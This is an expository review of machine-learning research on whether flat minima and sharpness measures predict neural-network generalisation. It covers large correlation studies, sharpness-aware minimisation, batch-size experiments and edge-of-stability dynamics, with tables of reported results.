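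Augmentation is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both sharpness and test error. A confounder can also create a correlation between quantities that have no effect on each other. For example, a high learning rate prevents gradient descent from settling where the curvature is large. If a high learning rate also improves test error for an unrelated reason, flatter networks will tend to generalise better even if flatness has no effect on test error.

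### A comparison of 10,000 convolutional networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures. The main set contained 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser each took one of three values, with one network for every combination. The rest were repeats and networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

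The researchers trained each network until its training loss reached about 0.01, rather than for a fixed number of epochs. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted their training data more closely than others, and training loss alone would have predicted much of their ranking by test error. They left out data augmentation because many networks trained with it could not reach that loss.

To reduce confounding, Jiang and colleagues also computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in only one setting, such as depth. They averaged the results over all combinations of the other six settings, then over the seven settings, to get a score called Ψ. A hypothetical measure that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

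The table shows how well some of the measures predicted the generalisation gap. One of them, the path norm, combines the sizes of the weights along every path from input to output.

| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, unscaled | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise | 0.293 | 0.360 |
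| Variation of the gradient between batches, at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Steps needed to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.264 | −0.279 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best measure was based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before training error exceeds 10%. It ranked about 74% of all pairs correctly. Its Ψ was slightly higher than that of the last row, which ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

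Networks that ended farther from their starting weights tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. One might expect the opposite from bounds that grow with that distance, such as those of Arora and colleagues and of Dziugaite and Roy. A valid bound only limits how large the gap can be, so it can still be a poor guide to which of two networks generalises better.

Optimisation speed was also a misleading guide to the generalisation gap. Networks that took more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller gaps, and this correlation was strongest among networks that differed only in dropout (−0.861). Dropout slows training and usually reduces the gap, so it could produce this correlation even if slow training did not help. Among networks that differed only in depth, those that took more steps tended to have larger gaps (0.440).

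### The objection to averages

A measure with a positive average coefficient can still fail badly for one hyperparameter. The unscaled sharpness bound had a Ψ of 0.398, an average that included coefficients of 0.816 for depth, 0.716 for learning rate and −0.359 for dropout. Someone who used the bound to choose between two dropout rates would usually have chosen the worse one.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a good theory of generalisation should hold throughout a range of training conditions. The paper therefore judges each measure by its sign-error, the rate at which it orders networks wrongly, under the conditions where it does worst. Suppose a measure ranks every pair correctly under nine sets of conditions and every pair wrongly under a tenth set. Its average τ is 0.8, but its worst sign-error is 100%.

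"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations, and concluded that "no measure is robust" on CIFAR-10 and SVHN together. Some measures did have low error under most conditions, and on SVHN alone some were fairly reliable under 90% of conditions. Requiring a measure to succeed under every condition is suitable for testing a proposed law of generalisation, which a single clear exception refutes, but is stricter than necessary for a rule of thumb.

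### Vision transformers, CLIP and BERT

Both comparisons used convolutional networks and small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness also predicts the performance of transformers and pre-trained models. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and a weaker one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and computed sharpness on the same training examples, so that all the networks in a comparison shared one loss landscape.

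Their main measure was the largest rise in training loss when each weight could change by up to 0.2% of its size. They computed it with and without dividing the classifier's outputs by their standard deviation, which corrects for the classifier's confidence.

The first group was 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Another team had trained them from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training). Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, a range wide enough for a useful measure to distinguish them.

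With the correction for confidence, adaptive sharpness separated the networks into two clusters, according to whether training had used dropout and stochastic depth, but the clusters did not differ systematically in test error. Without the correction, flatter networks tended to have higher test error. The researchers also added networks pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. These generalised much better than the others but were similarly sharp or sharper.

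The second group consisted of 72 classifiers based on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They were the base model and 71 versions that another team had fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Adaptive sharpness did not indicate which classifiers had the lowest test error on ImageNet. On shifted data, such as sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object, sharper classifiers consistently did better.

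The learning rate may explain why flatter classifiers did worse on shifted data in this setting. Higher rates led to flatter classifiers, but they also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger training set, which had made it robust to such shifts.

The third group was 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random seeds, which determined the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. All had similar test errors on the original task, which left little variation for a sharpness measure to predict. But on one set of sentences designed to expose reliance on superficial cues, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation τ between these errors and adaptive sharpness was still at most 0.04. For two unrelated rankings of 50 networks, τ falls between about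 −0.19 and 0.19 in 95% of cases.

The versions of BERT in this last comparison shared all their training settings, so differences in learning rate or augmentation cannot have hidden a relationship between sharpness and test error.

### Correlations within and between groups

The ImageNet networks differed from those in the earlier comparisons in architecture, training data and how closely they fitted that data. To separate the effects of these differences, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, data augmentation, use of mixup (training on blends of two images) and strength of sharpness-aware minimisation.

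The ResNets behaved much like the four networks in the invented example. Adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, but across all the ResNets the correlation coefficients were only 0.30 and −0.36. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and many had the same test error although their sharpness differed by a factor of ten. Their test error was therefore harder to predict from sharpness, even on a small data set and with training error close to zero.

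Within each group, networks trained at higher learning rates were flatter, as measured by adaptive sharpness. Flatness may therefore predict good performance only where a higher learning rate helps. A higher rate often helps when training a ResNet from scratch, but it can hurt performance when fine-tuning CLIP.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed, in a model simple enough to analyse, that the right sharpness measure depends on the data. A diagonal linear network has two weights for each input, uᵢ and vᵢ, and their product βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ is that input's coefficient. Under a simplifying assumption about the inputs, and with suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness at a global minimum is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|.

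For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the maximum are both 1. For (½, ½, ½, ½), the sum is 2 and the maximum is ½, so the first solution is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst case. A low sum is the better sign of good generalisation if the right answer depends on only one input, but a low maximum is better if it depends about equally on all four. No measure can therefore work for every data set, even for this model. The researchers trained 200 such networks on a task in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The average-case measure predicted test loss with a τ of around 0.8, but the worst-case measure could rank the networks in the opposite order.

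### Correcting for the symmetries of transformers

Da Silva and colleagues suggested that adaptive sharpness fails for transformers because it ignores the symmetries of their attention layers. They tested their geodesic sharpness, which removes those symmetries, on the same 72 CLIP classifiers and on 35 versions of BERT from the same source. They measured distance between weights in two ways, so the table gives two coefficients for geodesic sharpness. Each coefficient in the table relates a worst-case sharpness measure to the generalisation gap.

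| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP classifiers on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 versions of BERT | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

The correction strengthened the correlation in every case, so symmetries had probably hidden some of the relationship. But the sign of the correlation varied, with sharper CLIP classifiers having smaller generalisation gaps and sharper versions of BERT having larger ones. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledged that their measure is of limited use for prediction until someone explains what determines the sign.

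The sign of the correlation for the diagonal networks may be due to the data. The true coefficients in that experiment were again 90% zeros, so most inputs were irrelevant, but worst-case sharpness is lowest when a network bases its predictions on many inputs.

For CLIP, one possible reason is that the classifiers did not all fit their training data equally well. A classifier that fits less closely can have a smaller gap between training and test error because its training error is higher. It may also appear sharper, because the loss still slopes at its final weights. A smaller gap does not imply a lower test error here. Andriushchenko and colleagues used test error for their main comparisons, so the two sets of CLIP results do not contradict each other.

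### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Rényi Sharpness*, proposed that generalisation depends on how unevenly the curvature is distributed. They take the Hessian for the weights of a single layer and divide each eigenvalue λᵢ by the sum of all of them, which gives fractions pᵢ that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is then

−(1/(1 − α)) ln Σ pᵢ^α,

where α is a positive number other than 1. It is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

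Two layers with Hessian eigenvalues (4, 4, 4, 4) and (13, 1, 1, 1) have the same trace, 16, but with α = 0.5 Rényi sharpness is higher for the second (−1.00) than for the first (−1.39). Eigenvalues of (400, 400, 400, 400) would also give −1.39, although the loss would rise a hundred times as steeply. Rényi sharpness therefore measures how unevenly curvature is spread across directions and ignores its size, so it is not a measure of flatness in the usual sense.

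Their theoretical argument tries to connect changes in the weights to changes in the data. If a layer with weights W receives h + ρAh instead of h, where A is a matrix that rotates the input and ρ is small, its output is

W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h.

A small change in the layer's input therefore has the same effect as a small change in its weights. This supports a link between sharpness and generalisation if new examples resemble slightly perturbed training examples of the same class, but it provides little evidence about examples that differ in other ways.

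Zhang, Sun and Liu varied the learning rate, weight decay and optimiser, and compared their measure with the gap between test loss and training loss.

| Networks | Rényi sharpness, whole network | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | −0.54 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.83 | −0.76 |

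The coefficients for individual layers were often higher, reaching 0.92 for one layer of a larger ResNet. These are among the strongest correlations in this literature, but they are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reported results for whichever value of α gave the highest correlation in each case. They also proposed a rule for choosing α from the shape of the Hessian's spectrum, which agreed with the best value in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The choice of α is unlikely to explain all of the advantage over older measures, because the researchers also searched over 13 perturbation sizes for ordinary and adaptive sharpness.

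The larger uncertainty is whether the result extends beyond small images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the comparison did not include the full-size ImageNet networks or the fine-tuned language models from earlier tests. Adaptive sharpness had also looked promising on small data sets, but it failed for those networks and models.

### Tests for fragile measures

Zhang and Louis propose a different kind of test in *Position*. Small changes to the optimiser or learning rate often have little effect on a network's test error, so they should also have little effect on a measure that explains that error. Zhang and Louis call a measure fragile if it fails this test.

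Their main example is the path norm, which had done fairly well in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
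| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error curve was similar in all three cases. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example. It fell slowly with SGD but rose from about 0.01 to 1 with Adam at the same learning rate. A researcher who used only SGD and one who used only Adam could have drawn opposite conclusions about how the path norm relates to generalisation.

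These reversals concern the path norm, so they are not direct evidence against sharpness. A PAC-Bayes measure related to sharpness was less sensitive to such changes, but it gave nearly identical values for networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although these tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

Zhang and Louis also proved that, when normalisation layers cancel the scale of a network's weights, two different training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the sizes of the weights differ by orders of magnitude. Any measure that depends on raw weight size gives the two networks different values, even though their test error is the same. Adaptive sharpness should give them the same value, because it scales the perturbation of each weight to that weight's size.

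Zhang and Louis object to large changes in a measure only when predictions and test error stay almost the same. They agree that the measure should change when the predictions change. This addresses the objection that optimisers affect which solution training reaches, so a good measure should respond to them.

The number of weights was one of the most stable measures in their audit, but it cannot distinguish two networks of the same size, so passing the test is not enough either. They favour a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data, which ranked the three data sets correctly. However, this bound depends only on the architecture and the data, so it cannot show how the optimiser affects generalisation.

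### Better networks at sharper minima

Several studies report that regularisation improves networks while making them sharper. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, gave a reason to expect this with weight decay. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which makes a classifier less confident, and the logistic loss curves more at lower confidence. The Hessian can therefore be larger in a network that generalises better. In one of Granziol's experiments, a network 30 times as sharp as one trained with SGD had better test performance.

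Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, varied explicit regularisation and found that none of the flatness measures they examined correlated positively with generalisation. Better-calibrated networks, whose confidence more closely matches their accuracy, typically lay at sharper minima. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis extended the comparison to weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation. Networks trained with these methods were often sharper than those trained without them, yet more accurate and more robust.

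These results refute the claim that better networks are always flatter. Flatness may still help among networks with the same regularisation, as it seemed to for the ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2026) argues that flatness cannot cause generalisation. Bennett starts from the rescaling objection and holds that a quantity one can change without changing any prediction "cannot be the cause of anything". Bennett instead proposes weakness, which is roughly the number of ways to extend what the network has learned to further cases while remaining consistent with it. Weakness depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling does not affect it.

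Bennett compared 100 networks with identical architecture and training. Weakness had a correlation with generalisation of 0.374 on MNIST and 0.384 on FashionMNIST. For sharpness, the correlation on MNIST was −0.226, so sharper networks tended to generalise worse, as supporters of flat minima would predict. Weakness was the better predictor, but it accounted for only about 14% of the variance on MNIST.

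The rescaling argument does not apply to measures that rescaling leaves unchanged, such as adaptive sharpness. Flatness could also matter indirectly. If SGD tends to leave sharp regions and, from typical starting weights, the solutions in flat regions mostly generalise well, then flatness would help to explain which solution training finds, even though rescaling could later make that solution sharp.

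### What correlations can establish

If sharpness correlates negatively with test error in even one well-defined group of networks, then networks that are flatter by that measure do not always generalise better. Such a correlation cannot show that flatness never helps, because a confounder may hide the benefit. Even the versions of BERT, which shared all their settings, provide evidence about only one task and one family of sharpness measures.

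A positive correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap is harder to interpret. When Jiang and colleagues compared networks that differed only in learning rate, with six other settings held fixed, the best sharpness measure had a correlation coefficient of 0.762. However, the learning rate could have affected both sharpness and the gap.

To address this, they also measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap, when some of their settings are already known. For the best measure, the reduction was at least 5.4%, whichever one or two settings they took into account. A measure that ranked about 64% of pairs correctly would provide a similar amount of information. The 5.4% minimum was the highest for any real measure in their study, and it suggests that no one or two settings explain the whole correlation. They could not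 take all seven settings into account at once, because networks that shared all seven would differ only by chance, and the main set had just one network for each combination.

Held-out examples are usually better than any of these measures for choosing a network. If the true test error is 20%, an estimate from 400 new images has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the same noise level as in the last row of the first results table. Across all 2,187 networks, an estimate with that much noise had a τ of 0.714, compared with 0.484 for the best sharpness measure. The main reason to study sharpness is therefore to explain generalisation, which requires evidence about causes.

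Researchers can also change sharpness deliberately to see whether test error changes, but Jiang and colleagues warn that these results are hard to interpret too. A sharpness penalty changes the loss landscape and may make optimisation harder. The optimiser may already favour flat solutions, in which case the penalty would add little even if flatness mattered. Zhang, Sun and Liu tried a penalty based on Rényi sharpness. A ResNet-56 trained with it on CIFAR-100 reached 75.7% test accuracy, compared with 72.6% for SGD and 74.9% for ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation. To save computation, however, they used squared gradients in place of the Hessian, so the improvement may have come from some other effect of penalising gradients.

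## Experiments that change the optimiser

Correlations across many networks do not establish whether flatness causes good generalisation. A more direct test keeps the network and data fixed and changes only the optimiser. If two runs end with about the same training loss but different test errors, the difference comes from which low-loss solution each run reached.

### Small and large batches

Larger batches reduce the noise in SGD's estimate of the gradient. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-100). They trained each of six networks five times with each batch size, using Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving.

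| Network | Data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, 10% batch | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
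| Shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In the last row, the large-batch runs had test accuracy five percentage points lower than the small-batch runs, although they fitted the training data at least as well (99.6% training accuracy, compared with 99.1% for small batches).

To measure sharpness, Keskar and colleagues let each weight xᵢ move by up to 0.001(|xᵢ| + 1) in either direction and searched for the highest loss f_max in that region. Their measure is 100(f_max − f)/(1 + f), where f is the loss at the solution. If f is close to zero, a value of 422 means the loss can rise to about 4.2, and a value of 13 means it can rise to about 0.13. Most weights are much smaller than 1, so the permitted change barely depends on their size. The rescaling objection therefore applies to this measure.

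Early stopping would not have closed the gap. It helps when test accuracy peaks and then falls as the network learns the peculiarities of its training examples, but Keskar and colleagues saw no such peak in the large-batch runs.

"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" (Keskar et al., 2017) proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow basins, while large-batch training stays in the first basin it enters. The paper's results only partly support sharpness as the cause of the accuracy gap. On CIFAR-10, large batches made the shallow network 25 times as sharp and lowered test accuracy by 2.8 points, but the deep network lost only 2.0 points despite becoming 107 times as sharp. Data augmentation and some other remedies narrowed the gap, but the solutions remained relatively sharp.

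### Training for more updates

A larger batch also means fewer updates per epoch. With 50,000 images, an epoch has 391 updates at a batch size of 128 and about 12 at 4,096. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that the shortage of updates was the real problem. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so large-batch runs ended closer to the start than small-batch runs of the same number of epochs.

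They made three changes to large-batch training:

1. They raised the learning rate η. The variance of an update is roughly proportional to η²/M for a batch of M examples, so multiplying M by 32 and η by √32, or about 5.7, leaves the variance unchanged.
2. They computed the averages for batch normalisation over groups of 128 examples instead of the whole batch.
3. They trained for 32 times as many epochs, which gave the same number of updates as small-batch training.

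The table adds the changes one at a time. The Wide ResNet's small batch was 256, so its factor was 16 instead of 32.

| Network | Small batch | Large batch | Higher learning rate | Grouped normalisation | Same number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

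For the ResNet-44, restoring the noise in each step recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Only the extra updates recovered all of it.

Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing to train at a high learning rate could improve the final network even while validation error stayed level. The benefit appeared only when they later lowered the learning rate. A level curve is therefore weak evidence that further training would not help. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, but this does not rule out a shortage of updates.

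Hoffer and colleagues still thought that flat minima might matter. They suggested that the weights must move far to reach a wide minimum, and that this takes many updates. Their accuracy results do not depend on that explanation.

### Full-batch training

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without sampling noise by computing every gradient over all 50,000 training images.

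| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

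Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, which stops a single step from moving the weights too far. With clipping, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD. Better optimisation had closed most of the original gap in test error, but full-batch training still had an error of about 6% on new images, compared with 4% for SGD.

The gradient penalty closed the rest. It replaces the training loss L(θ) with

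L(θ) + (η/4) · average over blocks B of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²,

where L_B is the loss on one fixed block of training images. Later work derived this penalty for SGD by extending Barrett and Dherin's result on the finite steps of gradient descent. The average squared length of the block gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance between blocks. At a minimum of the training loss the full gradient is zero, but the penalty is still positive if the blocks pull the weights in different directions. It therefore favours solutions that suit every block separately.

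When Geiping and colleagues added the same penalty to SGD, accuracy rose from 95.70% to 95.81%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. This suggests that the penalty supplied something SGD already had.

Random cropping and flipping of images also add noise, so the researchers repeated the comparison without random augmentation. With no augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17% accuracy, compared with 84.32% for SGD at its usual settings and 90.07% for retuned SGD. With ten fixed, augmented copies of the data set, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%.

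Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation on this task. The experiment does not show how much gradient-based training itself contributes to generalisation, which researchers have studied by sampling weights without any optimiser. It also does not isolate the effect of flatness, because clipping and the penalty both produced solutions that looked flatter in plots of the loss.

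### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to lower sharpness directly. Its aim is to minimise the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights w. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at w and move uphill by a distance ρ, to w̃ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at w̃, return to w, and update the weights with that gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w̃).

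Sharpness-aware minimisation computes two gradients per step instead of one. To make the comparison fair on the CIFAR data sets, Foret and colleagues let ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs and used its best result.

| Network and data | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
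| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |

SAM also helped greatly when many training labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed CIFAR-10 training labels at a rate of 80%. A ResNet-32 then reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images when trained with SGD, and 77.9% when trained with SAM. In a separate test on a Wide ResNet, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

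SAM therefore lowers both curvature and test error, but this does not prove that the lower curvature caused the lower error. In the one-neuron network from the rescaling objection, SAM lowers curvature without changing test loss. The network's loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its largest Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum is a² + b². Near the minimum (2, 0.5), SAM's uphill step slightly changes the direction of the next gradient, and repeated updates move the weights along the valley towards (1, 1). The largest eigenvalue falls from 4.25 to 2, but the network computes the same function at every point in the valley.

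The theorem that Foret and colleagues used to motivate SAM concerns the worst nearby loss averaged over the whole training set. In practice, SAM takes a separate uphill step for each small group of examples, and they found that smaller groups gave better test performance. To first order, the highest loss within distance ρ for a group is its current loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. At a minimum, the gradient for the whole training set is zero, so only the curvature term remains, but the gradients for small groups can still be large and cancel each other. SAM with small groups therefore also penalises differences between examples' gradients, much like the penalty that Geiping and colleagues used, and some of its benefit may come from this rather than from reducing curvature.

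The SAM update above leaves out some second-order terms from the gradient of the worst nearby loss. Including them matched SAM's stated objective more closely but made test performance worse in an initial experiment. If SAM helped only by lowering worst-case loss, one would expect the more exact update to do at least as well. Wen and colleagues' experiments on toy networks also suggest that flatness alone doesn't explain generalisation, because in one architecture SAM found a solution that generalised well even though equally flat solutions memorised the data.

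### Pushing networks away from flat solutions

Some of the strongest evidence that flatness matters comes from the opposite intervention. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) started from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples but begins to generalise only much later. They measured relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the loss in one layer with the size of that layer's weights and is low when the solution is flat. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the measure stayed high while the network memorised and fell sharply at about the time the network began to generalise.

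Timing alone does not show which change caused the other, so Han and colleagues trained image classifiers with a term that rewarded sharpness. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained this way throughout reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a vision transformer reached about 38% instead of 43%.

In other runs they removed the term partway through training. On CIFAR-10, the relative flatness measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal at epoch 200 to 1.9 at the end of training. Validation accuracy rose to the usual level after a delay, which resembled grokking. Two small language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences showed a similar pattern.

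The result is more informative when compared with neural collapse, the tendency of a network's last hidden layer to give all examples of a class nearly the same representation. Neural collapse also often accompanies good generalisation, but when Han and colleagues added a term that discouraged it, validation accuracy did not change. Interfering with a geometric property of the network therefore does not always damage generalisation.

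The word "necessary" in Han and colleagues' title is stronger than the evidence supports. The ResNet trained against flatness still generalised to a large extent, reaching 60% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%. Rewarding curvature also discourages confident predictions, because logistic loss curves most when a classifier is uncertain, and this may itself have harmed generalisation. Han and colleagues acknowledged that the added term conflicts with the ordinary loss. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the term, which helped the networks recover.

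Han and colleagues also note that discouraging flatter solutions by this measure harms generalisation, but encouraging them does not substantially improve it. They take this as evidence that SGD already reaches fairly flat solutions. The result would also fit the simpler explanation that extreme sharpness is harmful but differences within the normal range matter little.

### The edge of stability

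The learning rate η also affects sharpness, even without SAM or gradient noise. Gradient descent cannot normally settle where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is above 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that during full-batch training this eigenvalue rises until it reaches 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, and then hovers around that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling in the long run. Lowering the learning rate makes the eigenvalue rise again until it reaches the new limit.

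The one-neuron network shows how instability can reduce curvature instead of making training diverge. Write r = ab − 1 for the error. One step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b², the imbalance between the two weights, by exactly

1 − η²r².

With tiny steps, the imbalance between the weights hardly changes, so training ends at a nearby point in the valley. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the limit on the largest eigenvalue is 4, so training cannot settle near (2, 0.5), where the eigenvalue is 4.25. The error grows and alternates in sign, and each step makes the weights more balanced. Once the eigenvalue is low enough, the error shrinks and training settles at a point where the eigenvalue is just below 4.

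In many simple problems of this sort, the final curvature can be well below the limit of 2/η, whereas in neural networks it usually ends just under it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function whose final curvature is also close to 2/η and proved why.

### Weight norm and sharpness

A higher learning rate forces training towards flatter solutions, but these may be worse in other ways. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained networks by full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates. In each comparison, all runs started from the same small weights and stopped at the same training loss, so differences in training loss could not explain differences in test error.

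The critical learning rate was about 2/s, where s is the greatest sharpness (largest Hessian eigenvalue) reached during training with very small steps. Below this rate, the learning rate η hardly affected the final sharpness or weight norm. Above it, the final sharpness fell in proportion to 1/η and the weight norm generally rose. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers.

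The solutions with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error. With 5,000 MNIST images and squared loss, test error was lowest at an intermediate learning rate and rose at lower and higher rates. The same U shape appeared more weakly with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and logistic loss, but it did not appear when those images were used with squared loss.

Matveev and colleagues also analysed a diagonal network that predicts Σ wᵢ²xᵢ, trained on a single example with positive inputs. They proved that, among the solutions that fit the example exactly, the one with the smallest norm uses only the largest input, while the flattest uses only the smallest.

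Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 1) and the training example has inputs (1, 2), so its answer is 3. Any solution must satisfy β₁ + 2β₂ = 3. Its squared weight norm is β₁ + β₂, and its largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4(β₁ + 4β₂). The table gives the smallest-norm solution that keeps this eigenvalue within the limit 2/η, and its expected squared error on inputs drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

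| Learning rate | Largest eigenvalue allowed | Coefficients | Squared norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 25 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 16 | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.167 | 12 | (3, 0) | 3 | 5 |

The best solution lies between the smallest-norm one at the top and the flattest one at the bottom. Real gradient descent follows this idealised rule only approximately. Matveev and colleagues found that gradient descent often diverges at learning rates for which sufficiently flat solutions still exist. This may be why the right-hand side of the U does not always appear in experiments.

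As in the earlier linear model, the best solution depends on the true coefficients. If they had been (0, 1.5), the training example would have been the same, but the lowest learning rate in the table would have been the best. Matveev and colleagues likewise found a simple classification problem in which the flattest solution beats the smallest-norm one.

### SGD and label noise

SGD can also lead training to sharper solutions. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied deep linear networks trained on noisy labels. For small learning rates, they treated SGD as minimising the training loss plus the gradient penalty that Geiping and colleagues had added by hand. Among the solutions with the lowest training loss, SGD should then reach one where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. They proved that all such solutions have the same sharpness,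 measured by the trace of the Hessian, so the final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights.

A network with two inputs and two outputs shows why the steadiest solution may not be the flattest. Suppose each output should equal the matching input, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. The signal for output i passes through a weight pᵢ in the first layer and a weight qᵢ in the second, with pᵢqᵢ = 1. The trace of the Hessian is

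2(p₁² + p₂² + q₁² + q₂²),

which is lowest, at 8, when every weight is 1. If the label noise for output i has variance sᵢ, the average squared gradient for a single example is

(s₁ + s₂)(p₁² + p₂²) + 2(s₁q₁² + s₂q₂²).

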